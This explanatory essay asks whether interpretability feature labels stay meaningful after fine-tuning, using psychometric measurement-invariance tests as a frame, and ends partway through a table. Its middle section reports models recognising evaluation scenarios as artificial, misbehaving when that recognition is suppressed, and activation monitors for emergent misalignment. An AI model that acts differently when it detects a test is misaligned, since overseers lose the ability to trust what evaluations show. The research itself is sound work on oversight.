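# Do interpretable features mean the same thing before and after fine-tuning?

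## What is a feature dictionary, and why might its labels stop being true?

A feature dictionary is a long list of directions in a language model's internal number space, each with a short label such as "refusal" or "medical advice". Researchers use it to break the model's internal state into a few named parts. They usually build it for one version of one model. Developers then train that model further (fine-tuning), for instance to turn it into a chat assistant or to make it refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the numbers that the dictionary describes but not the labels, so researchers have to test whether the labels are still true of the new model. This matters in practice because at least one company, Anthropic, has relied on such labels when checking a model before release.

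### More concepts than dimensions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often a few thousand numbers long. Most of the dictionaries discussed here describe the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, so an activation from the middle of the stack combines the outputs of all earlier layers.

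Single numbers in an activation seldom match anything a person could name. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the model records the concept by adding some amount of that direction to the activation. But a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and models need more than that. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions.

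Models can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates it in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

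The price is interference: reading one concept picks up a little of the others. The price can be low. Among $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, as Liu and colleagues set out, the largest overlap cannot fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}},$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$ when $\nu$ is much larger than $m$. For 4,096 dimensions that floor is about 0.016, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. If one tolerates somewhat more overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, as *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and the theory in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives exponential room even when the next layer may use only linear operations to read the features out. Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open models and found strong superposition in all of them.

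This affects labels in two ways. No concept has a direction to itself, so moving one direction can change how we read its neighbours. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* also argues that the overlap between related concepts carries meaning, so they probably overlap more than they have to.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual way to learn a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few parts. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it has two steps:

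$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per dictionary entry, and each entry is called a latent. Multiplying by $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives each latent a score for how far the activation points along its row. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. To produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ adds one direction for each latent kept, in proportion to its score. So each latent has an encoder direction that determines its score and a decoder direction that contributes to the reconstruction.

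Training minimises only the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, and no one specifies which concepts the latents should represent. Researchers hope that a network forced to rebuild each activation from very few latents will learn meaningful ones, and with a large enough dictionary it often does. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

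Other designs differ mainly in how they select which latents fire. The older ReLU design sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty on the total, which also shrinks the remaining scores. JumpReLU, which *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used for Google's Gemma 3 models, learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any score below it to zero. The design in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shares the allowed number of active latents across a batch of inputs during training, then uses those batches to estimate a fixed threshold for later use.

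These details matter once the model changes. Take a latent with encoder direction $w$ and fixed threshold $\theta$, which fires when $w \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) > \theta$, and suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation. The latent now fires whenever the old activation would have satisfied

$$w \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}) > \theta - w \cdot \delta.$$

The threshold itself is unchanged, but it has in effect moved by $w \cdot \delta$. A TopK dictionary has no fixed threshold, but a latent can stop activating because others now score higher, even if its own score stays the same.

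McDougall and colleagues use "latent" for the learned direction and "feature" for the concept that the model is supposed to hold. Even in an unchanged model, a latent can fail to match its feature fully. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how a latent for words that start with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific latents have absorbed those cases.

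### Where the labels come from

The directions in a dictionary start out without labels, and there are far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have a second language model do it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran the model under study over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the activating words marked, asked what the excerpts had in common, and used the answer as the label. They estimated that this costs about $200 per million latents.

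The label is then tested by giving it to a scoring model with a mixed set of texts. The model has to identify which texts activate the latent, a task Paulo and colleagues call detection. In a stricter variant, fuzzing, particular words are marked and the model has to judge whether those words activate the latent. A label that scores well on fuzzing but badly on detection probably identifies the right word but omits the context.

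A latent's label depends on which texts the explainer model is given. The simplest practice is to use only the texts on which the latent fired most strongly. When Paulo and colleagues did this, the labels were clear and fitted those texts, but they missed much of what activated the latent more weakly. When the texts were sampled evenly across all activation strengths, the labels were sometimes too vague to be useful. The source of the texts also matters, because a latent may fire on one collection and never on another. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of latents on average never fired on the web sample, compared with 1% on a collection closer to the dictionary's own training data.

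An explanation can also score well despite being too broad. Gao and colleagues recount a case from earlier work in which a latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well. That explanation included all the cases where the latent fired, but also many where it didn't.

A label is best treated as a hypothesis about behaviour, which is how *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes it. The survey counts a label as weakly supported if it rests on selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it predicts which unseen texts activate the feature and which don't. Stronger support requires testing the label on near misses, which are texts chosen to resemble the concept without being instances of it. All of these tests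 use one model's activations, so a label that passes them on the base model is still untested on the fine-tuned one. Labels are also imperfectly reliable even when the model stays the same.

### Two measures of fit

Before anyone trusts an old dictionary on a new model, they usually check whether it still rebuilds the activations. The standard measure is unexplained variance, or FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,x\|_2^2}.$$

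The numerator is the average squared error of the reconstruction, and the denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation. The ratio is 0 when reconstruction is perfect and above 1 when it is worse than guessing the average. Some papers instead report explained variance, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines as one minus this ratio.

FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not the model makes use of what went missing. Recovered next-token loss tests that. One replaces the activation with its reconstruction in the middle of a run and sees how much worse the model predicts the next token. In the formula of Karvonen and colleagues the score is

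$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^{*}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation set to zero. With invented losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the score is 0.98.

This measure makes reconstructions seem better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%, yet Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. McDougall and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the increase in loss directly.

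Both measures average over the whole dictionary. A few latents among a million could change their meaning completely and hardly move either number.

### What fine-tuning changes, and why people keep the old dictionary

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, freezes them and trains small add-on matrices. Either way, the same text can produce different activations afterward, while the dictionary's encoder, thresholds and labels still come from the old model. Changes in the layers before the dictionary's layer alter the activations it receives. Changes in later layers don't affect those activations for a given text, but they alter what the model does with them, so a latent could still detect "refusal" perfectly and no longer affect whether the model refuses.

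One could train a fresh dictionary for every version, but that takes a lot of compute and storage. The first Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B and 20 pebibytes of stored activations, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Its successor took about 110 petabytes of storage and has more than a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues instead started from the base-model dictionaries and trained them further on chat data, which saved training time and let users compare the base and chat versions directly.

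Existing labels are another reason to keep the old dictionary. Generating new ones costs only $200 per million, but a person has to check the automatic labels for important latents, and those checks don't carry over to a new list of latents. The strongest reason is probably comparison over time. We need to use the same dictionary in March and June to tell whether a model represents something more strongly in June.

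### Two uses that depend on stable meaning

In a prominent example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports a study of what changed inside the model during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They then ranked latents by how much their average activation rose from an early snapshot to the final model.

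Several latents related to fakery were among the ten that rose most on scenarios built to tempt the model into misconduct. One, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", ranked first on two of the four test sets, third on another and fifth on the last. People wrote that label by hand, although most of the dictionary's labels came from an automated pipeline. The researchers saw minimal change on ordinary pretraining documents. They concluded that the model's internal representation of the misconduct scenarios as artificial grew stronger over training. They suspected that the ability to recognise a test was present near the start and became more salient.

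Anthropic also steered the model, pushing its activations away from these directions and others related to testing. The unaltered model never misbehaved on 100 of the tempting scenarios. With some of the directions suppressed, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of them, while suppressing ten random latents produced no misconduct. This is decent evidence that some of these directions affect the final model's conduct, but it doesn't settle the comparison over time. That comparison requires "Fake or suspicious content" to mean the same thing in both snapshots, which stable reconstruction error can't establish for a single latent. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, remarked on being tested significantly more often than its predecessors. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, cite the Sonnet 4.5 work as a success for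 model diffing, which means comparing models through their internals. They extend the approach with crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two models at once.

The second use is an alarm during fine-tuning. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it from activations, using seven trait directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, instead of SAE latents. Before the fine-tuning under study, they ran the model with instructions that embodied each trait and instructions that contradicted it, and took the difference between the average activations as that trait's direction. They then kept the directions fixed. Every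 ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts, measured how far the average activation had drifted along each direction, and used the seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers.

The method worked well on unseen fine-tuning data. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous by the behavioural test; the monitor missed four of these and raised five false alarms. But harmless fine-tuning also moved the model along the same axes. In a matched experiment on advice about extreme sports, the harmless version shifted Llama 3.1 8B 72% as far as the dangerous version did, but produced almost no misaligned answers. When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA runs to full fine-tuning, the monitors still usually ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones, but missed over a fifth of the dangerous ones at the old cut-off. Nghiem and colleagues advise reading the seven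 traits together as a joint coordinate system, rather than treating each as a clean measure of the trait it is named after.

### An invented example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company has a latent with the label "dangerous chemistry". On a fixed set of 10,000 chats it fires on 3% before fine-tuning and on 9% after. The chats are identical both times, so the users' requests cannot explain the rise. (Had each model written its own replies, the texts would differ too. On one of its test sets Anthropic measured prompts only, which avoids this.)

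The fine-tuned model may represent dangerous chemistry more often, for instance because safety training has taught it to consider misuse whenever someone asks about bleach. The latent may also fire on faint traces of the concept that used to fall below its threshold, such as those in ordinary chemistry homework. Or it may now respond to something else, such as the cautious tone of safety warnings on any subject. The invented figures below show that all three changes can produce the same total.

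| | Chats where the model represents the concept | Latent fires on those | Latent fires on the rest | Latent fires overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.5% | 80% | 0.2% | 3% |
| After: concept more common | 11% | 80% | 0.2% | 9% |
| After: threshold moved | 3.5% | 98% | 5.8% | 9% |
| After: latent responds to something else | 3.5% | 30% | 8.2% | 9% |

The company would respond differently in each case. If the concept has become more common, the fine-tuning has changed how the model handles chemistry, and someone should find out why. If the threshold has moved, the alarm needs a new cut-off. If the latent responds to something else, the label is wrong, and the alarm now misses most of the chats it was meant to catch. The dashboard shows only the last column. To fill in the others, the company needs a measure of the concept that does not come from the latent.

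## How do psychologists test whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups?

Psychologists face the same problem when they compare questionnaire scores. If women score higher than men on an anxiety questionnaire, or patients score lower after therapy, the construct (the property the questionnaire is meant to measure) may really differ, or the questions may work differently in the two groups. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so psychologists look for the answer in the pattern of responses across several questions. Their vocabulary also suits labelled latents.

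### The definition

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same amount of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, credits the formal version to Mellenbergh:

$$F(X \mid \text{construct}, \text{group}) = F(X \mid \text{construct}).$$

$F$ is the whole distribution of the score $X$, not only its average. The groups may differ in how anxious they are, but the definition requires that an equally anxious man and woman have the same chance of getting each score. Groups can be defined by sex, country or age, or be the same people at two points in time. Invariance for one grouping doesn't guarantee it for another. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between men and women but fail when they are also divided by age.

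To test the definition, psychologists need a model of how the construct produces the answers. They usually use the factor model, which for a single question (an item) is

$$x = \tau + \lambda\,\eta + \varepsilon.$$

The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the average answer rises when the construct $\eta$ rises by one unit, and the intercept $\tau$ is the average answer when the construct is at zero. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, including carelessness and anything peculiar to the item. If the construct averages $\kappa$ in a group, the group's average answer is $\tau + \lambda\kappa$. The loadings affect how the items vary together, because two items that both depend strongly on anxiety will rise and fall together from person to person.

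### Four levels of invariance

Configural invariance, the least demanding level, requires the same items to depend on the same constructs in both groups, though the sizes of the loadings may differ. "I sleep badly" might reflect anxiety in most adults but mainly being woken by the baby in new parents. The item would then measure anxiety in only one group. If configural invariance holds, a researcher can report that the answers have the same structure in both groups, but can't yet compare amounts of a construct between them, because each group's scale still has its own unit and zero.

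Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which gives the two scales the same unit. If an item has a loading of 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other, a therapy that lowers anxiety by one unit in both groups will lower the average answer by 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Someone who assumed equal loadings would wrongly conclude that the therapy worked half as well in the second group. With metric invariance, researchers can compare the sizes of changes, how widely people in each group vary, and how strongly the construct is related to other constructs measured in the same way.

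Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, so that the scales share a zero. Most psychologists require this level before they compare group averages. Suppose the loading is 0.8 in both groups but the intercepts are 2.0 and 2.5. If the construct averages 1 in both, the average answers are 2.8 and 3.3. A researcher who converts this 0.5-point gap back into units of the construct gets a difference of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, although the groups are equal. Correlations between items don't reveal the error, because adding half a point to everyone's answer leaves them unchanged. Meredith, who calls this level strong factorial invariance, therefore insists that researchers model the averages as well as the way items vary together.

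Equal intercepts do little to make scores comparable if the loadings differ. If the intercept is 2.0 in both groups but the loading is 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other, two people from different groups who are both at 1 on the construct differ by 0.4 points, and two who are both at 3 differ by 1.2. Because the size of the bias depends on how high people are on the construct, researchers test the levels of invariance in order, with loadings before intercepts.

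Strict invariance also requires equal error variances in the two groups. This matters most when someone uses scores to make decisions about individuals. Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores at least 4.0, and an applicant's ability gives them an expected score of 3.0 whichever group they belong to. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in one group and 1.0 in the other, the applicant has a 2% chance of being hired in the first group and a 16% chance in the second. Meredith argues for this reason that fair selection requires strict invariance.

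Strict invariance also rules out a difference that the scalar test misses. Answers to an item about public speaking reflect a person's anxiety and also their attitude to public speaking in particular. If that attitude affects answers more strongly in one group but averages out to zero in both, the loadings and intercepts stay equal, and only the leftover variance is larger in that group. The item then passes the scalar test even though it breaks the definition of invariance. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing constructs at all. Many researchers stop at scalar invariance, which is reasonable if they only want to compare averages.

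### Comparing models with and without the constraint

Researchers test each level by fitting two versions of the factor model to the same data. For example, one version may let the loadings differ between groups while the other requires them to be equal. The second version is nested in the first, meaning it adds constraints to the same model, so it can never fit better. Researchers then check whether it fits worse by more than chance would explain.

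Meredith illustrates this with scores on 12 cognitive tests from 86 women and 71 men, all about 53 years old. His preferred model had three underlying abilities and let some tests have different intercepts and error variances for the two sexes. Forcing the error variances to be equal removed two free parameters and raised chi-square, a measure of misfit, by 8.04. Chance alone would produce a rise above 5.99 only one time in twenty. Forcing the intercepts to be equal as well added eight constraints and raised chi-square by 47.78, from 143.27 to 191.05, when the corresponding limit for the rise is 15.5. So the three shared abilities could not account for all the differences between the sexes.

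One of the tests at fault was Information, a test of general knowledge. Meredith thought this was almost surely because these men had more education than the women. If so, the test measured schooling as well as the ability it was meant to measure. He suggested that item bias usually arises this way, from an additional property that is irrelevant to the test's purpose and differs between the groups.

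Chi-square has a well-known drawback. For a given real discrepancy, the excess misfit grows in proportion to the sample, so with enough data the test will reject any constraint that isn't exactly true. Researchers therefore often use the comparative fit index (CFI) instead:

$$\mathrm{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_{\text{model}} - df_{\text{model}}}{\chi^2_{\text{baseline}} - df_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The baseline is a model in which no item is related to any other, $df$ is the number of degrees of freedom, and negative differences count as zero. Larger samples increase the top and bottom of the fraction together, so the index stays about the same.

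Cheung and Rensvold (2002) simulated comparisons between two groups and measured how 20 fit indices changed when they added invariance constraints. They recommended three, including the change in CFI, because these did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Their rule, now standard, is to reject the constraint if CFI falls by more than 0.01. But Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, simulated non-invariant data and found that a limit of 0.002 generally worked well. If CFI falls from 0.962 to 0.955 when the intercepts are made equal, the questionnaire passes under the first limit but fails under the second. The usual cut-offs also come from simulations with two groups, while many surveys compare dozens of countries.

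### Partial invariance and the anchor problem

Full scalar invariance is rare in real data, so most applied researchers now use partial invariance, a compromise that Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed in 1989. When a few items have loadings or intercepts that differ between groups, the researcher estimates those values separately for each group and keeps the rest equal. The equal items serve as anchors, which put both groups on one scale. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used this approach to examine whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China could share a scale.

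Researchers often find the items to release by using modification indices, which estimate how far chi-square would fall if they dropped one constraint. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, lists two other common methods. In alignment, researchers look for the scale on which most items differ very little between groups and a few differ a lot. In direct comparison, they test items against each other without fixing an anchor in advance.

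All of these methods face a circular problem. Finding the invariant items requires a common scale for both groups, but building that scale requires knowing which items are invariant. The problem arises because a construct has no natural zero. A group's average answer depends on $\tau + \lambda\kappa$, so with a single item one can always raise $\tau$, lower $\kappa$ to compensate, and predict the same data. Adding items narrows the possibilities only if one assumes something about how bias is spread among them.

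A made-up example shows how much depends on that assumption. Four items have loadings of 1 in both groups. Group B's average is 0.6 higher than group A's on the first three items and equal to it on the fourth.

| Assumption | Difference in the construct | Bias in items 1 to 3 | Bias in item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most items are sound | 0.6 | none | −0.6 |
| Item 4 is the sound one | 0 | +0.6 each | none |
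| Biases cancel out on average | 0.45 | +0.15 each | −0.45 |

The three rows reproduce the four averages equally well, so researchers can't use a fit statistic to choose between them. Under partial invariance, they choose the first row because it needs the fewest exceptions. That is sensible if one question was mistranslated, but it goes wrong if three of the four questions share a fault. The best protection is to choose an anchor question for reasons that don't depend on the scores, such as that it is a simple factual question that both groups understand in the same way.

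### Checking one item at a time

Makers of school and admissions tests usually check each item separately. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if people from two groups who have the same level of the construct respond to it differently. A raw difference in how the groups respond is not enough to show DIF, because the groups may differ in ability.

The Mantel-Haenszel method separates the two for items that people either pass or fail. It sorts everyone by total score on the test and compares the groups only among people with similar scores. At score level $k$, let $A_k$ people in the first group pass the item and $B_k$ fail it, let $C_k$ people in the second group pass and $D_k$ fail, and let $N_k$ be the total number of people at that level. The pooled odds ratio is

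$$\alpha_{\text{MH}} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}.$$

A value of 1 means that people with the same score have the same odds of passing the item in either group. A value above 1 means the item favours the first group. In the invented figures below, each group has 400 people.

| | Low scorers who pass | High scorers who pass | All who pass | $\alpha_{\text{MH}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
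| First group | 40 of 100 | 240 of 300 | 70% | |
| Second group, no DIF | 120 of 300 | 80 of 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Second group, with DIF | 90 of 300 | 72 of 100 | 40.5% | 1.56 |

In the middle row, the groups differ by 20 percentage points overall, but only because the second group has more low scorers, so the item is fair. In the last row, the second group does worse at both score levels, and the odds ratio rises to 1.56. Educational Testing Service, a US testing company, treats ratios between about 0.65 and 1.53 as negligible. It counts DIF as large when the ratio is above about 1.89 or below about 0.53 and the excess is statistically reliable. An item at 1.56 would be intermediate.

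This method uses the total score as its anchor, so the circularity comes back. If half the items on a test favour one group, the totals do too, and the method will compare people with the same total who are not equally able. Test makers reduce the problem by removing suspect items from the total and running the analysis again, which works if there are few of them. The method can also miss an item that favours one group at low scores and the other at high scores, because the two effects cancel in the sum.

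### How similar are two sets of loadings?

Sometimes researchers have analysed two groups separately and only want to know whether a factor found in one is the same as a factor found in the other. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares the loadings of the same items in the two analyses:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_{i1}\lambda_{i2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_{i1}^2 \,\sum_i \lambda_{i2}^2}}.$$

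Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the two groups' lists of factor loadings, and it equals 1 when the lists are proportional. Researchers who match latents between dictionaries often compute the same cosine between the latents' directions.

Proposed cut-offs for "the same factor" range from 0.80 to 0.95, and *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes them as mostly rules of thumb. To find a better basis, Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge (2006) asked people who use factor analysis to judge how similar pairs of factors were, then compared the judgements with the coefficient. Values from 0.85 to 0.94 corresponded to fair similarity, and above 0.95 the factors could count as equal. Significance tests help little because they often give a positive result for values below 0.80, even for factors that researchers know to be different.

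The coefficient can exceed 0.95 even when one item fails completely. Suppose eleven items all have loadings of 0.7 in the first group, and in the second group one loading drops to zero while the others stay the same. Then $\phi = \sqrt{10/11} \approx 0.953$, so the factors count as equal even though one item no longer measures the construct. The coefficient also doesn't depend on intercepts, so even a perfect score can't justify comparing the groups' averages.

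### Before and after

In a before-and-after study, the two groups are the same people at two times, and the treatment itself may change how they answer. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976), studying planned changes in organisations, distinguished three kinds of change, which are defined here as in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980). Alpha change is real change, measured on a stable scale. Beta change is recalibration, as when a worker rates a colleague's behaviour 2 before a training course and rates identical behaviour 3 afterwards. Gamma change is redefinition. After a leadership course, "peer leadership" may mean something quite different to the people answering, in which case comparing their scores from before and after is virtually meaningless.

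Researchers have to test for gamma change first, then beta change, because it makes no sense to correct a scale that now measures something else. They can call a difference alpha change only after ruling out both.

Bedeian and colleagues also proposed a way to detect and undo beta change. Each person rates how things are and how they would ideally be, both before and after. By their definition, an ideal cannot undergo alpha change, so a shift in the ideal ratings must come from a change in the scale or the concept. For each person, the researcher fits a line that predicts the later ideal ratings from the earlier ones. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 mean that the scale has not changed. An intercept of 1 and a slope of 1 mean that ratings have shifted up by one point, so the researcher changes an earlier "actual" rating of 2 to 3 before comparing it with the later one. A weak correlation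 between the two sets of ideal ratings may mean gamma change, but a badly administered questionnaire can also cause it.

The ideal ratings are not an especially safe anchor, because training courses often aim to change what people want from their workplace. If a course raises or lowers those ideals evenly across the questions, the procedure will treat a real change in aspirations as a change in how people use the rating scale.

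Oort later expressed the same distinctions in the factor model, in work on patients' ratings of their own health, where researchers call a change in the meaning of the answers a response shift. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) explains his procedure using the example of cancer patients who answer nine questions before and after chemotherapy. The researcher first finds a factor model that fits both occasions, here with physical, mental and social health as the constructs, and then forces all loadings and intercepts to be equal across the two occasions. If the fit gets clearly worse, the researcher finds out which items are responsible and in what way. The researcher compares the averages of the constructs only after these steps, leaving the affected items free to differ between occasions.

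In their example, with reconceptualization, the question about work relations might begin to depend on physical health after treatment. With reprioritization, anxiety might get a larger loading on mental health because uncertainty about the disease now matters more. With recalibration, patients who get used to nausea might rate it lower at the same level of physical health. Recalibration can hide a decline in patients' health from the hospital. Suppose physical ill-health rises by 0.5 units and the nausea question has a loading of 0.8, so the average answer should rise by 0.4. If the question's intercept has also fallen by 0.4, the average stays the same.

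The two vocabularies line up with the levels of invariance roughly as follows.

| What changes | Golembiewski's term | Oort's term | In the factor model | First level to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the construct | alpha | true change | average of the construct | none |
| Zero of an item's scale | beta | recalibration | intercept | scalar |
| How strongly an item reflects the construct | partly beta | reprioritization | size of the loading | metric |
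| Which items reflect the construct | gamma | reconceptualization | loading becomes zero or stops being zero | configural |

The third row doesn't fit neatly into one category because Bedeian and colleagues count a stretched scale as beta change, while Oort treats a larger loading as a sign that the item has become more important to the construct. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* explains that Oort's original version also counted a change in error variance as a kind of recalibration. Verdam and colleagues leave out changes in error variance because they don't affect the comparison of averages.

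None of this shows that the treatment caused the shift, since patients may also answer differently because time has passed or because they have seen the questions before. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* used data from three randomised trials to check whether items whose loading or intercept changed in the therapy group had also changed in the control group. A shift that appears only in the therapy group is much better evidence that the therapy changed the meaning of the answers.

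### Does invariance have to hold at all?

Many psychologists regard scalar invariance as a condition for comparing averages, and large international surveys often fail it. Some researchers think the condition itself is the problem. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance*, argue that failures often come from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If half the people in one country answer yes to a yes/no question, the variance of the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95% say yes in another country, it is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. An item that varies so little can hardly vary together with the others, so its estimated loading changes even if people in both countries understand the question identically. Welzel and colleagues conclude that non-invariance doesn't prove that people understand the questions differently. They also argue that it doesn't reduce how well a set of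 items predicts the things it should, and they judge measures by that instead.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues make three objections to the position of Welzel and colleagues. First, they argue that Welzel's team gives too little reason for treating a value index as a combination of its items, much as a price index combines prices, and ignores the problems this creates for validation. On that view the items need not correlate, whereas in the factor model they should, because the construct causes the answers. Second, factor models designed for answers in a few ordered categories can recover strong relationships near the end of a scale. Third, checking a score against related variables across countries already assumes that the score is comparable. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), a reply to this and another critique,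 Welzel's team repeated that non-invariance is an artefact of differing averages on closed scales, and supported this with a mathematical proof.

A failed invariance test doesn't show what caused the failure, and a scale with a fixed end is a plausible cause. But the failure still matters, because in a country where nearly everyone already gives the top answer, the construct can rise a good deal while the score hardly moves. This is the same problem as the halved loading. Prediction is also a weak check on averages, because adding half a point to every score in one country doesn't change any of the correlations within that country.

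Robitzsch and Lüdtke object to the requirement on other grounds. They argue that "true" differences between groups can never be known separately from the measured ones. When items disagree, as in the four-item example, the size of the group difference depends on how the items are weighted, and the data don't determine the right weights. They are especially critical of partial invariance, because it may compare Poland and Germany on one set of items and Poland and Austria on another. Dropping an item can also change what the questionnaire measures, if the item behaves differently between groups for reasons that are part of the construct. They would rather keep every item, weight them equally, and report the disagreement between items as extra uncertainty in the result. In their experience with long cognitive tests, many items tend to have small biases, in both directions, which suits averaging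 better than a search for a few bad items.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke's argument about identification is correct, and it limits what any invariance test can establish. It doesn't make testing useless, and they themselves accept it as a way to screen for items that need a closer look. They reject removing items by a statistical rule alone, without independent evidence about why those items behave differently.

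A questionnaire can also pass at the scalar level and still show a false difference between the groups' averages. For example, if people in one country tend to agree with any statement, and this raises their answer to each item in proportion to the item's loading, the factor model will attribute the whole rise to the construct. All the loadings and intercepts will then look equal across the groups. To detect a shift that all the items share, researchers need evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as interviews about how people understood the questions.

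## What would it mean for a model's feature to be invariant?

Psychologists' tests can apply to a feature dictionary in two ways. Researchers can treat a latent like anxiety itself, a hidden quantity that helps produce the numbers they observe, or like a question about anxiety, whose answer is only evidence of something else. The choice matters in practice because a latent's direction can stay the same while the things it fires on change, and vice versa. Researchers who want to steer a fine-tuned model with an old "refusal" direction mainly need to know that the direction hasn't moved, while those who use a "dangerous chemistry" latent as an alarm need to know that it still fires on the same things.

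### Latents as factors

An SAE's decoder has the same form as the factor model. It splits an activation into

$$x = b + Wz + e,$$

where $b$ is the offset, the columns of $W$ are the decoder directions, $z$ records how strongly each latent fires, and $e$ is the part that the reconstruction misses. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) writes the factor model for many items at once as $X = \Lambda Y + \varepsilon$, with the loadings in $\Lambda$, the factors in $Y$ and no intercepts. So each of the activation's few thousand coordinates corresponds to a question, each token to a person who answers, and each model to a group. The loadings of a "refusal" latent are the entries of its decoder direction, which give the rise in each coordinate when the latent fires one unit more strongly.

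The four levels of invariance then become four requirements on a pair of models.

| Level | For a questionnaire | For a feature dictionary | Example of failure after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Same items depend on the same constructs | Both models need the same latents | The chat model needs a latent for a role that the base model never played |
| Metric | Equal loadings | Decoder directions match | The "refusal" direction has turned |
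| Scalar | Equal intercepts | Offsets and firing thresholds match | "Dangerous chemistry" fires on ordinary homework |
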